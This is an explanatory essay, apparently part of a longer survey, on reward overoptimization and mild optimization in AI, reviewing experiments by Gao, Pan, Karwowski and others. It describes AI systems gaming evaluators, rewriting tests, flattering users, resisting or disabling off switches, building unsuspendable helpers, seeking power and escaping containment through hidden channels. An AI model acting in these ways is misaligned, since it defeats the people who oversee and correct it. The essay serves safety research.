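**Off switches.** Suppose a robot gets a utility of 1 for a full cauldron if nobody presses its suspend button, and 1 for being suspended if somebody does. It has a reason to get someone to press the button if it is more likely to succeed at being suspended than at filling the cauldron, and a reason to prevent this if the reverse is true. One proposed repair adds a constant to the reward for being suspended, so that the best expected utility is the same whether or not the button is pressed. This removes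 the incentive to influence the button, but Yudkowsky notes that the robot then plans as though nobody will ever press it. It has no reason to avoid disconnecting the button in the course of its work, and it may build helpers that nobody can suspend.

**Containment.** The password machine leaked information through the timing of its replies, despite the fortress around it. An AI searching for a way out of any container would look for channels that its builders hadn't recognized. Arbital mentions that patterns of memory access can make a computer's hardware transmit on mobile phone frequencies. A metal cage would block that route, but not the next unexpected one. The people who read a contained system's messages are also part of the container, and nobody has security guarantees for a human brain. Arbital concludes that no container can reliably hold an AI far more intelligent than its builders.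 This claim is hard to test, and it doesn't mean that containment is useless against weaker systems.

### How much recorded cases can prove

The behaviors that Wang and colleagues collect show that faulty evaluators and tests are a practical problem for language models, but they don't by themselves show that harder optimization causes the failures. When a model rewrites its tests, we learn that the tests had a flaw and that training or search led the model to exploit it. Isolating the effect of harder optimization requires keeping the model and the tests the same and varying only how strongly the process selects for the score. Researchers have run such controlled experiments, mostly with reward models.

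Collections of cases also leave out flaws that no system has found and exploits that nobody has noticed, so they can't provide a failure rate.

Wang and colleagues describe an escalation in which models first exaggerate surface features such as length, then take shortcuts in reasoning, then manipulate the judge, and finally alter the environment that produces the score. They attribute this to rising capability and stronger optimization. This is plausible, but models tend to gain more access to their environment at the same time. A coding agent with permission to edit files can change a test file, while a chatbot that can only produce text can't, however hard anyone trains it. Some of the apparent escalation may therefore come from giving models more tools.

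### Mildness as a second line of defense

Arbital's entry on safety argues that designers should fix flaws even if a gentler search would be less likely to find them, and it supports this with examples from software. The developers of OpenBSD, an operating system built for security, treat every crash as a security flaw, however exotic its cause. A crash shows that the program can behave in ways its programmers didn't intend, even if nobody can yet see how to exploit it. NASA would fix a space probe that crashed only when seven planets lined up, even though that won't happen during the mission. The entry concedes that such care could be a waste of money for a word processor, and is better suited to systems where the first serious failure could leave no chance to recover.

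Mild optimization can still multiply existing risks, so it protects best when designers have removed the common failures. With a probability cap of 1,000, the one-in-a-million disaster described earlier happens at most once in a thousand jobs. If designers leave in a flaw that causes a disaster once in 5,000 jobs, the same cap allows it in as many as one job in five.

Patching failures as they appear is a poor substitute for mild optimization. In a talk, Yudkowsky imagines an AI whose programmers want it to produce smiles. At first it does so by making people's lives better. After an upgrade it thinks of giving them heroin, and the programmers add a penalty for administering drugs. A smarter version then looks for a way to make the brain produce its own opiates, which the penalty doesn't cover. Yudkowsky calls this the nearest unblocked strategy. The patch removes one option but leaves the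 reason for choosing it, so the new best option is often very similar to the old one. Mildness instead weakens the search for all such options, including those nobody has listed.

Mild optimization is still a fallback. Arbital's first line of defense is an AI whose goals don't lead it to do harm, and the entry proposes testing this by asking whether the AI would hurt us if it knew everything and could do anything. A mild optimizer with a flawed goal could fail the test, because it may still rank a disaster highest even though it doesn't pursue the highest-ranked outcome. If its mildness stopped working, nothing in its goal would keep it from pursuing that disaster.

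Extra safeguards also don't always help. In 1926 German engineers added a reflector to the Enigma cipher machine, which sent each letter back through the wheels. This made the cipher more complicated, but it also meant that no letter could stand for itself, which codebreakers exploited. Similarly, a design that combines mildness with an impact penalty and an off switch has more parts that can interfere with one another. Two safeguards that each fail once in a hundred cases will fail together once in ten thousand only if their failures are independent, and designers would need a reason to believe that they are.

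### Does the argument apply to systems that don't search?

Most of these examples involve a system that searches for whatever its evaluator rates highest. Some critics think this setup is the real source of the trouble, because searching for the highest-rated plan in effect means searching for plans that the evaluator overrates. They argue that designers should avoid this design, and they see little reason to think that every intelligent system will work this way.

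The critics' best evidence comes from how people treat those they love. Someone who loves their brother has an imperfect representation of what is good for him. If powerful optimization always destroyed whatever an imperfect representation left out, giving this person more intelligence and time should eventually lead them to ruin the brother's life by his own standards. Most people would expect the opposite. The person doesn't generate a trillion plans for the brother and carry out the one with the highest rating. If they understood that this procedure picks plans that are rated highly by mistake, they would have a good reason not to adopt it.

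This is a serious objection to the claim that any error in an AI's values must end in disaster, but it is less damaging to the case for mild optimization. A defender can answer that people are safe in this respect because they don't search very hard, which would be an example of the mildness designers want. The critics can fairly reply that someone still has to show that AI systems will, by default, search harder than people do. The evidence from people is also limited, since nobody has observed a human with vastly more intelligence and power than anyone has today.

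A stronger reply is that training applies pressure even if the finished system never searches for anything. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring kinds of output more common. Suppose 1% of a model's answers flatter the user, the evaluator slightly overrates flattery, and each round of training multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by 1.1. After 100 rounds, more than 99% of the answers are flattering. This can happen without the model planning to exploit its evaluator or even representing it. Wang and colleagues describe training as search pressure in this sense, and say that retraining the evaluator alongside the model often leaves their shared blind spots in place. Developers add pressure when they train several versions and release the one with the best test scores.

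This reply extends the stress argument to far more systems, but to a narrower set of flaws. Training can only reinforce behavior that the model tries, so a very rare exploit may never appear, and a good starting model may rarely try bad behavior. Once training stops, a model that doesn't search will keep the bad habits it has learned but won't look for new flaws. The optimization pressure returns if developers have the model compare long plans or use best-of-n to select its answers.

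## What happens in experiments as optimization pressure rises?

Measuring the true objective is the expensive part of a controlled experiment with language models, because people would have to rate thousands of answers at every level of optimization pressure. Most of the evidence therefore comes from experiments in which a program or simulator supplies the true score.

In many of these experiments, the true score rises and then falls, as in the three-output example. But the fall is far from universal, and work from 2026 makes it clearer when to expect one.

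### A large model in place of people

In 2022 Gao and colleagues at OpenAI avoided the cost of human ratings by using a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as better. The researchers then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels to serve as proxies. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the stand-in for people should be much larger than the proxies because human preferences are too complex for a real reward model to capture fully.

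They then optimized a language model from the GPT-3 family against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning. The gold score rose, peaked and fell, while the proxy score kept rising. To describe the curves, let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the original one. KL grows with the square of a small change, so d behaves more like a distance. The gain in gold score over the original model was close to

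$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. Roughly, α sets how fast optimization helps at first and β sets how quickly the help runs out.

The best-of-n gain peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL. The decline is gradual when measured in draws. If the peak came at 100 draws, the formula implies that the gain would reach zero at about five million. The reinforcement learning gain reaches zero at about 7.4 times the KL at which it peaks.

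Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data on up to 1,000 draws, then used it to predict the gold score well for up to 60,000. This test is the most convincing evidence for the formula, because it's easy to find one that fits existing data. The reinforcement learning formula is less trustworthy near zero, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

As the proxy grew, β shrank smoothly, so the gold score peaked higher and fell more slowly. More labels also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, the proxies did little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, while going over the same comparisons four times left it unchanged.

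The size of the language model mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion because its answers were better to begin with. But the gold score peaked at nearly the same KL for both. Two sizes aren't enough to establish a trend.

Gao and colleagues also used their formula to estimate the value of pausing to collect fresh labels and train a new proxy. Splitting a distance d into k equal stages adds βd log k to the final gold score, so going from one stage to two helps as much as going from two to four. They didn't test this, and the calculation assumes that α and β are the same at every stage.

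The fall can't come from normally distributed noise alone, which would reduce the gain without ever reversing it. Gao and colleagues mostly attribute it to extremal Goodhart, as when a proxy keeps rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

The main weakness of the experiment is that it uses another reward model, the gold model, in place of human judgment. The gold model has flaws of its own, and the curves don't measure the gap between its scores and what people want. It also shares an architecture with the proxies, so they may make some of the same mistakes. If they all overrate long answers, padding raises both the proxy and gold scores and looks like a real improvement. Quality as judged by human readers could then peak earlier than the gold score. Gao and colleagues add that their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for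 models that can.

### Sudden drops, and when to stop

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found that the true score can change abruptly. A smooth change would let developers stop in time, provided they could measure the true score now and then. Pan et al. built nine flawed proxies for four simulated tasks: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They then made the agents more capable, mostly by enlarging their networks, instead of measuring KL. The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and for four of those five it fell suddenly at a particular network size.

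In one traffic simulation, the true objective was mainly short commutes and the proxy was high average speed. An agent with a small network merged its car onto the highway, which slowed the other cars a little. An agent with a larger network stopped its car on the ramp and never merged. This raised the average speed, because the many cars on the highway no longer had to slow down for the one on the ramp, but the people in the stopped car never finished their commute. Tests of only the smaller agents would not have revealed this failure.

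The remaining four proxies caused no drop in true reward. One of them rewarded the Atari agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Agents with larger networks flew better, survived longer and also scored more points in the real game. But the tally depends partly on how the pressure rises. An Atari proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement counts as harmless, yet longer training on such a proxy eventually lowered the true reward.

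These results seem to conflict with the finding that larger language models don't overoptimize more, but a difference between the experiments probably explains this. Gao and colleagues started from models that could already write well and compared them at equal KL. Pan and colleagues compared agents that had learned their behavior from the proxy, and only the more capable ones learned the exploit. These agents had no sensible base distribution to stay close to, so a limit on distance from one wouldn't translate directly to their setting.

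*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives an explanation for why the true reward starts to fall that doesn't depend on noisy scores or unfamiliar inputs. In a simple example, a cleaning robot works an eight-hour shift. Cleaning a room takes one hour and doing a load of laundry takes two. Each is worth 1 to the owner, but the proxy counts only laundry. At first the robot cleans two rooms, does one load and stands idle for four hours, for a total value of 3. Optimizing the proxy fills the idle time with two more loads, which raises the total to 5. After that, the robot can do more laundry only by skipping the rooms, so it ends with four loads and no clean rooms, for a total of 4.

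Karwowski and colleagues describe this geometrically. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the agent takes each action in each situation, and each reward function as a direction. If the proxy's direction is less than 90° from the true reward's, moving the point straight along the proxy's direction also raises the true reward. But the limits on what the agent can do confine the point to a region with flat walls. When the point reaches a wall, it has to slide along it, and moving in this new direction may lower the true reward.

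The same geometry provides a stopping rule. Suppose the designer knows that the true reward points within an angle θ of the proxy. A step at an angle φ to the proxy is then at most φ + θ away from the true reward, so it can't lower the true reward if φ + θ is 90° or less. In the cleaning example, θ is 45°. The step that swaps rooms for laundry has a φ of about 63°, which takes the sum above 90°, so the rule stops the robot at 5, the best point on its path. Designers rarely know θ, though, and a cautious guess will often stop the optimization too early.

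Karwowski and colleagues also estimated how common the downturn is. They generated small artificial environments, such as grids and random networks of states, and paired a random true reward with proxies at various distances from it. The true reward dropped at some point in 19.3% of the experiments. They call the effect common but not universal, which seems fair. The percentage means little outside their study, because it depends on how they sampled the environments and proxies, and it includes small drops as well as large ones.

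### Is there a law for the gain?

The square root of KL in Gao and colleagues' curves was an empirical pattern. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, replace it with an exact result for exponential reweighting, the $e^{k\,g(x)}$ rule, which produces the largest possible expected score for the KL it uses. The proof takes only a few lines. Write B for the base distribution, P for the reweighted one, and Z for the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Then

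$$\log \frac{P(x)}{B(x)} = k\,g(x) - \log Z$$

Averaging both sides over P turns the left side into the KL divergence from B to P. Averaging over B turns it into minus the divergence taken the other way round. Subtracting one equation from the other removes Z and leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_P[g] - \mathbb{E}_B[g] = \frac{1}{k}\Big(D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,B) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(B\,\|\,P)\Big)$$

Monteiro Paes and colleagues say that this disproves the square-root pattern. It does disprove the pattern as a general law, but the pattern still holds when scores in the base distribution follow a bell curve. If that curve has standard deviation σ, reweighting moves the whole curve up by kσ² without changing its width, and both divergences equal k²σ²/2, so the gain is exactly σ√(2·KL). If scores have a ceiling, the gain has to level off.

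This formula covers only the score under optimization. A second one covers any other quantity v, such as the true value:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[v] - \mathbb{E}_B[v] = \mathrm{Cov}_B\!\left(v,\; \frac{e^{k\,g}}{Z}\right)$$

At low pressure, the right side is approximately k times the covariance between v and g. So the true value initially rises if its correlation with the proxy in the base distribution is positive, and falls if it is negative. As k grows, the weights shift toward the top-scoring outputs, and this correlation matters less.

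Monteiro Paes and colleagues also compared real methods with the theoretical limit on two tasks, summarizing posts and avoiding harmful answers. Best-of-n came close to the limit at every level of KL, while two common reinforcement learning algorithms stayed well below it. This fits the earlier finding that reinforcement learning uses more KL than best-of-n. The comparison measured how efficiently each method raised its own score, not whether the answers got better.

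A further gap in the 2022 work was the amount of data, for which Gao and colleagues found no clean formula. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If a proxy has learned from M comparisons and the system may move at most K nats from its base distribution, the gain in true reward can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

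where p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Their model assumes independent, normally distributed rewards, so an answer that never appeared in a comparison looks average to the system. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and the best of N draws from a bell curve is only about σ√(2 log N) above the mean. Past that point the system has used up what the labels can tell it, and more optimization can't help.

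The formula suggests limiting optimization to a K close to log(pM). Doubling the data raises that limit by only about 0.7 nats. For best-of-n, where KL is roughly log n − 1, this allows twice as many draws. The bound implies that the true reward plateaus rather than falls once K passes the limit, because nothing in the bound forces the reward down.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 draws. The peak grew in line with √(log M), which explained 99% of the variation for the smallest proxy. Plain log M fitted almost as well for that proxy, and the data weren't enough to tell which was better. For the larger proxies with noise-free labels, √(log M) fitted significantly better. The pattern also held,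 though less closely, when about a third of the labels were wrong.

More data therefore helps very little, since 500 times as many comparisons increase √(log M) by only 40%. Still, the theory simplifies a great deal. Real reward models learn from resemblances between answers, and p is a crude substitute for that. The gold scores in the experiment weren't normally distributed either, so the good fit is somewhat surprising.

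### When the error is in a common output

Mild optimization can work when a curve has a peak, since a system that stops near the peak gets most of the benefit. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) constructs a case with no such peak. In it, a model can produce five outputs, and two different proxies score them.

| Output | Base probability | True value | Proxy A | Proxy B |
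|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A is nearly accurate for the three common outputs but overrates the two rare ones. Proxy B is nearly accurate for every output except a, which is worthless and makes up half of what the model produces. Without optimization, the expected true value is 0.31 (0.3085 before rounding). The table below shows how best-of-n changes it. Wahi reports the peak and final value for proxy A, and the other entries come from the same inputs.

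| Draws | True value with proxy A | True value with proxy B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 0.68 | below 0.01 |
| 32 | 0.49 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 0.29 | 0.00 |

With proxy A, the true value more than doubles by eight draws, then declines toward 0.10 as the model converges on e. Exponential reweighting gives a similar curve that peaks at 0.67 and falls to 0.40 at the strongest setting Wahi tried. With proxy B, the true value falls from the first extra draw. The covariance formula explains the difference, since the correlation between proxy and true value in the base distribution is about 0.93 for A and −0.43 for B.

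Wahi also tried a deliberately limited method, meant to resemble editing a model's instructions. It can only shift probability along one fixed feature of the outputs, up to a set strength. The limit works well under proxy A, where the true value ends at 0.60 because the method can't concentrate probability on e, but it fails badly under proxy B, where the true value ends at 0.04.

This happens because a common output needs very little amplification. Output a already has a probability of one half, so even a probability cap of 2, which would be extremely strict by the standards of the earlier examples, allows the system to produce nothing else. A limit on KL has the same weakness. Wahi notes that if the proxy's error varies over a range of width M across the outputs, a KL of D nats can increase the average overrating by at most

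$$M\sqrt{D/2}$$

For the limited method under proxy B, M is 0.95 and the KL is about 0.44 nats, so the formula gives a maximum increase of 0.44. The actual increase is 0.39, which is within that bound, but the system still lost nearly all its value.

A system that moves further from its base distribution can even have a smaller error than one that moves less. In another of Wahi's examples, a system that moves 0.28 nats from the base never overrates its outputs more than the base does, because it moves away from the output with the error. A system that moves only 0.013 nats, but toward that output, has the larger error.

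Mild optimization therefore protects against errors that are rare in the base distribution. It can't handle common errors, but ordinary testing can find them. Someone who reads ten random outputs from Wahi's model has a 99.9% chance of seeing a, and can notice that proxy B rates this worthless output at 0.90. They have only about a one-in-three chance of seeing d or e, the outputs that ruin proxy A. Mild optimization limits the damage from many of the errors that testing would miss. But testers won't recognize a common error, even when they see it, if they misjudge the same outputs as the proxy.

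Language models show something like proxy B when they agree with a user who is wrong, which is called sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sorts prompts by whether the reward model scores agreement or correction higher, and then applies best-of-n. More draws make sycophantic answers more frequent on prompts where agreement scores higher, and rarer where correction does. The same optimization pressure on the same model therefore does harm or good depending on the direction of the proxy's error.

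### How general is the rise and fall?

Overoptimization can occur without a separate reward model. Some methods train a language model directly on people's comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found the same rise and fall with these methods. The pattern also appeared in the robots, traffic simulations and grid worlds, so it is unlikely to be peculiar to one setup.

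But an imperfect proxy doesn't have to produce it. Wahi cites an analysis of selection methods by Khalaf and colleagues (2025), which allows for four outcomes as optimization increases: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, an immediate fall, and a fall followed by a recovery. In the simplest case of steady improvement, the proxy overrates every output by the same amount. It still ranks the outputs correctly, so more optimization only helps. There was also no drop over the range tested for some of the nine proxies that Pan and colleagues built, and in about four-fifths of Karwowski and colleagues' experiments. Stronger optimization might still have caused one.

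A rising true score can also hide damage. In *CriticHack* (2026), which studies robots trained on visual rewards, the task success rate rose with optimization while one kind of failure became more frequent. A developer watching only for a drop in overall success would have missed it. Wahi reports that in a working system, a prompt change raised an AI judge's pass rate on one criterion from 23.1% to 80.0%, mainly because the output imitated the judge's favored vocabulary. The system's precision at finding defects, which was its actual job, stayed the same.

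Much less of the evidence comes from human judgment. Pan and colleagues cite direct evidence from a 2020 text summarization experiment by Stiennon and colleagues, in which people judged the summaries to be worse after a model had over-optimized its learned reward. The more detailed curves, including those from 2026, come from experiments that use another model as the judge, and Aouad and colleagues say they have yet to test human preferences.

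Human ratings are also only a proxy. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. The raters approved of what they saw, so a curve of their ratings would have shown improvement throughout.

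## Would an AI stop once its goal is met?

A maximizer keeps going even when its goal has a ceiling. If its utility is 1 when at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, a second pink car adds no utility. But it will still try to make it more certain that at least one car is pink, and the ceiling doesn't limit the resources it will use to do so.

Suppose the AI has painted the car and is 99.9% sure that the job worked. It can inspect the car and repair any fault, and each inspection removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. The tenth inspection adds less than a trillionth to the expected utility, but the maximizer still does it, because its utility function gives no weight to the resources used. Arbital traces the problem to Cromwell's rule, the principle that a reasoner should never be completely certain of a matter of fact. If the AI can always become a little more certain by using a little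 more energy, it will use all the energy it can get.

Penalizing the AI for effort would make it stop sooner. With a penalty of one-millionth per inspection, it would inspect the car three times, because a fourth inspection would gain only 0.9 millionths. But the penalty has to cover everything the AI might do. If it covers inspections but not guarding the car, the maximizer will guard the car day and night.

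### What a satisficer rules out

A satisficer that accepts any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95 can paint the car, inspect it once and stop. It can also surround the car with an army, because a plan that succeeds with probability 0.99999999 also passes the threshold.

The satisficer's behavior therefore depends on how it chooses among acceptable plans, which the threshold doesn't specify. If it takes the first one it finds, its safety depends on the order of the search. If it chooses at random, the result depends on how many of the acceptable plans are extreme. If it picks the fastest plan or the one that uses the fewest resources, it is maximizing speed or minimizing resource use, and it has the usual problems of a maximizer.

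A threshold on expected utility can also let through absurd gambles if utility has no ceiling. Suppose utility is the number of paperclips and the threshold is 9. A plan with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips has an expected utility of 10, so it passes, even though it will almost certainly produce nothing. The pink-car satisficer avoids such gambles only because it has both a threshold and a ceiling, which limits the utility of any outcome to 1.

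### Why a satisficer may become a maximizer

One of the plans a satisficer can accept is to turn itself into a maximizer. Stuart Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, based his argument on the inequality

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{an agent maximizes } U] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{an agent satisfices } U]$$

where U is the utility. A maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes makes a different one, so the maximizer does at least as well unless other agents penalize it for being a maximizer. If a satisficer could pass its threshold by following some complicated plan, it could also pass by becoming a maximizer and leaving the plan to its new self. For an AI that can rewrite its own code, this may be the easier way. Armstrong concluded that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers,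 unless their designers have found a very good way to ban the move.

The inequality shows only that becoming a maximizer is acceptable to a satisficer, which is weaker than the title's claim. A satisficer whose present plan already passes the threshold has no reason to prefer the change. A commenter on the post gave an example where a satisficer does have a reason. Sally, a satisficer with a threshold of 9 paperclips, is on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses, she gets 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so her expected total before the toss is 8.5, which is below her threshold. As a maximizer she would refuse the 9 and get 10, which raises her expected total to 9, so she has to become a maximizer to meet her target.

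This works only because Sally decides one move at a time. If she could commit to a whole strategy before the toss, she could plan to refuse the first offer. Her threshold also equals the best expected total anyone could get in this game, and a satisficer with a threshold that high has to act like a maximizer whether or not it changes its code. With a threshold of 8.5, she could leave her code unchanged.

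A weaker version of the argument seems harder to refute. An agent is reflectively consistent if it approves of its own way of deciding, and reflectively stable if it would also reject the alternatives. A satisficer is consistent but not stable, because remaining a satisficer and becoming a maximizer both meet its threshold. A maximizer is usually stable, because becoming a satisficer would lower its expected utility, so the change tends to be from satisficer to maximizer. If a satisficer chooses at random among acceptable plans, and each decision has a one-in-a-thousand chance of turning it into a maximizer, the chance that it has changed is 63% after 1,000 decisions and 99.3% after 5,000.

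Armstrong also considered requiring the AI to stay above its threshold in the future, but reported that he couldn't get this to work. Once the AI reached the threshold, it could blind itself or switch itself off, which would prevent new information from lowering its expected utility.

### Delegating the job to a maximizer

An AI that can't rewrite itself could still build a maximizer. Another commenter on Armstrong's post considers this the more realistic danger, because a machine that gathers resources without limit is often a simple and effective way to meet a modest target. The machine would keep running after the target is met, even if the satisficer itself does nothing more.

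Yudkowsky's Arbital entry on mild optimization counts a helper's work as part of the work of the AI that built it, however little effort the building took. Building another mild optimizer could be acceptable, but building a strong one would not be. A limit on effort alone doesn't distinguish between the two. Yudkowsky points out that a sufficiently clever person who wants to avoid work may start building an AI to do it, since that takes only a bounded amount of effort.

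It is hard to say what counts as a helper. A thermostat is a very weak optimizer, since it pushes a room toward one temperature, and most large plans involve many devices like it. Some of the optimization may also happen inside the AI. A satisficing broomstick might contain a routine that improves its memory use as far as possible. Arbital notes that the broomstick's goal would then be limited, but one of its parts would still have an unlimited goal.

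Measuring optimization by results would avoid having to classify devices. A one-in-a-trillion outcome counts as the same amount of optimization whether the AI brings it about directly or through a helper. But the AI would have to apply this measure before acting, so it would need to predict what the helper will do, which is difficult if the helper is more capable than the AI.

### Do satisficers tend to seek power?

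A satisficer might be dangerous even if it never creates a maximizer. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, proved that agents following many decision rules, including satisficing, tend to seek power, a tendency people usually associate with maximizers. Power here means being in a position to achieve a wide range of goals, which requires staying alive because a dead agent has no options.

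They illustrate the result with the video game Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can get either an apple or a cherry. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. In each case, the maximizer takes the best outcome, and the satisficer chooses at random among outcomes worth at least 3.

| Utility of dying | Chance that the maximizer survives | Chance that the satisficer survives |
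|---|---|---|
| 0 (two cases) | 100% | 100% |
| 5 (two cases) | 100% | 50% |
| 10 (two cases) | 0% | 50% |

Both agents survive two-thirds of the time on average, as would an agent that picked one of the three outcomes at random. If an agent's choice depends only on utilities and we average over every way of assigning them to outcomes, each outcome is equally likely by symmetry, and two of the three require survival. If gaining power opened up 500 times as many outcomes as going without it, the average chance of choosing an outcome that requires power would be 500 in 501.

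The theorem compares numbers of cases rather than averages. Suppose the outcomes that require power contain n copies of the outcomes that don't, where each copy comes from swapping outcomes one for one. Then, for any utility function, at least n times as many reassignments of its values favor power as favor going without it. In the Pac-Man example, n is 2. The satisficer favors survival in two of the six cases and is evenly split in the other four, so it never favors death. Turner and Tadepalli prove the result for any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available options. This includes minimizing utility, exponential reweighting, and best-of-n when every option is equally likely to be drawn. It also includes quantilizers with a uniform base distribution, although quantilizers are usually proposed with a base distribution that favors ordinary actions.

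The theorem gives every reassignment of the values equal weight, but designers don't choose goals that way. A designer who wants a pink car won't write down a random rearrangement of that goal, so a result about most rearrangements is weak evidence about the goal the designer does write down. David Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* argues that such theorems don't establish the claims on which the argument for an AI catastrophe depends.

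For the result to hold, the agent must also be choosing among final outcomes and be able to reach them. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a random destination rather than turning the steering wheel at random. A Pac-Man who moves at random will probably die early. The result also doesn't apply to agents too weak to reach the outcomes in question. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an older learning algorithm called DQN never gets out of the first room, so no choice of reward can direct it to outcomes elsewhere. A stronger algorithm, Go-Explore, can reach them. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms will generally be easier to redirect, and therefore more prone to seek power.

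The theorem undermines the hope that a threshold makes an agent safe regardless of its goal and options, though it doesn't show that any particular satisficer will seize power. To avoid the result, a decision rule has to depend on something about the options besides their expected utilities.

### Aiming for a range

If an agent's goal is only to reach a threshold, it still succeeds when it overshoots by a vast amount. SatisfIA, a project at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, designs agents whose goals can also have an upper limit. Jobst Heitzig, who leads the project, began publishing the work in 2024 as *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs*. An aspiration is a set of acceptable expected values for one or more measured quantities. For example, a shopping agent might have to bring back exactly ten apples or oranges at no more than a euro each, so it would fail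 if it brought back eleven.

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) shows how an agent can keep to such a goal over many steps. The agent first works backwards from the end of the task to find which expected totals it can achieve from each situation. The exact set of achievable totals can have a complicated shape, so the agent approximates it using a few reference policies. When there is only one quantity, two policies are enough, such as delivering as little as possible and delivering as much as possible.

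Suppose a robot has to pump an expected 100 liters of water into a cauldron. Half the time the water pressure is high and the pump can deliver anything from 0 to 200 liters. Otherwise the pressure is low and the limit is 120. Before the robot measures the pressure, it can achieve an expected total of anywhere from 0 to 160 liters, and the target of 100 is 62.5% of the way up that range. Once it measures the pressure, it sets a new target at the same relative position, which is 125 liters if the pressure is high and 75 if it is low. These average 100, so the robot still meets its original goal in expectation.

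When the agent chooses between actions, it sets the probabilities itself. If one tap can deliver at most 80 liters and another at least 120, it can average 100 liters by aiming for 80 with the first and 120 with the second, and choosing between them with equal probability. If the target is a range instead of a single number, the agent moves the whole range to the new position and shrinks it where it doesn't fit. Many policies usually satisfy this kind of goal, so the agent can pick one candidate action by any method, including a safety criterion, and then add others to balance it. The algorithm makes the freely chosen action as likely as the target allows.

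Dima and colleagues prove that the agent meets any achievable aspiration if it has a correct model of a finite environment, fully observes its situation, and never returns to an earlier situation. The time needed to prepare for a task grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions between situations. Dima and colleagues also conjecture that this time grows on average in proportion to the number of measured quantities, and their numerical tests support this. These results concern whether the agent hits its target and how much computing it needs, and don't establish that it is safe.

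The target also applies only to expected values. The robot above meets its goal exactly, yet it either overfills a 100-liter cauldron or leaves it a quarter empty, although it could have delivered 100 liters at either pressure. Different reference policies would fix this case. The designer could also add spilled water as a second quantity and limit its expected value to 1 liter. The chance of a 25-liter spill would then be at most 1 in 25. But such a limit helps only with side effects the designer thought to measure.

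The safety criteria are meant to cover the rest, but Dima and colleagues describe them as heuristic, and criteria that sound reasonable can easily go wrong. Suppose the robot has four hours to pump 300 liters, at up to 100 liters an hour, and tries to avoid extremes by keeping the amount left to pump near the middle of the range it can still achieve. It will pump at full power for the first two hours and at half power for the last two, even though a steady 75 liters an hour would have been more moderate.

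An upper limit excludes some disasters that a threshold permits. If the aspiration is an expected total between 0.95 and 1.05 pink cars, the AI can't fill galaxies with them. But it could still build an enormous machine to make sure there is exactly one, since that plan is within the range. It could also hand the job to a maximizer with the same goal. If an agent has one measured quantity and chooses at random among the options within its range, its choice depends only on expected values, so Turner and Tadepalli's theorem applies to it as well. An aspiration-based agent therefore depends on its safety criteria to exclude these plans. The criteria can do this in principle, because they can cover how a plan reaches its target, but nobody has shown that any of them does so reliably for a capable agent.

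### Language models that know when to stop

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies Simon's idea of satisficing to a different problem, in which several reward models score a language model's answer. Its method optimizes the most important score and only requires the others to pass thresholds. This could prevent a model from sacrificing harmlessness, for example, to become slightly more helpful. But the method sets no level at which to stop optimizing the main score.

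Other researchers train models to recognize when to stop thinking. *CaRT* (2025) fine-tunes a model on pairs of nearly identical examples, one where stopping is right and one where it isn't, along with written reasons for the decision. *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents* (2026) teaches an agent to recognize when it has reasoned enough to choose its next action, using only the text of the reasoning. Both methods save computation, but *CaRT*'s stated aim is the best possible performance. An agent trained this way could still keep inspecting the car, deciding quickly each time to inspect it again.

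## What is a quantilizer, and what does it guarantee?

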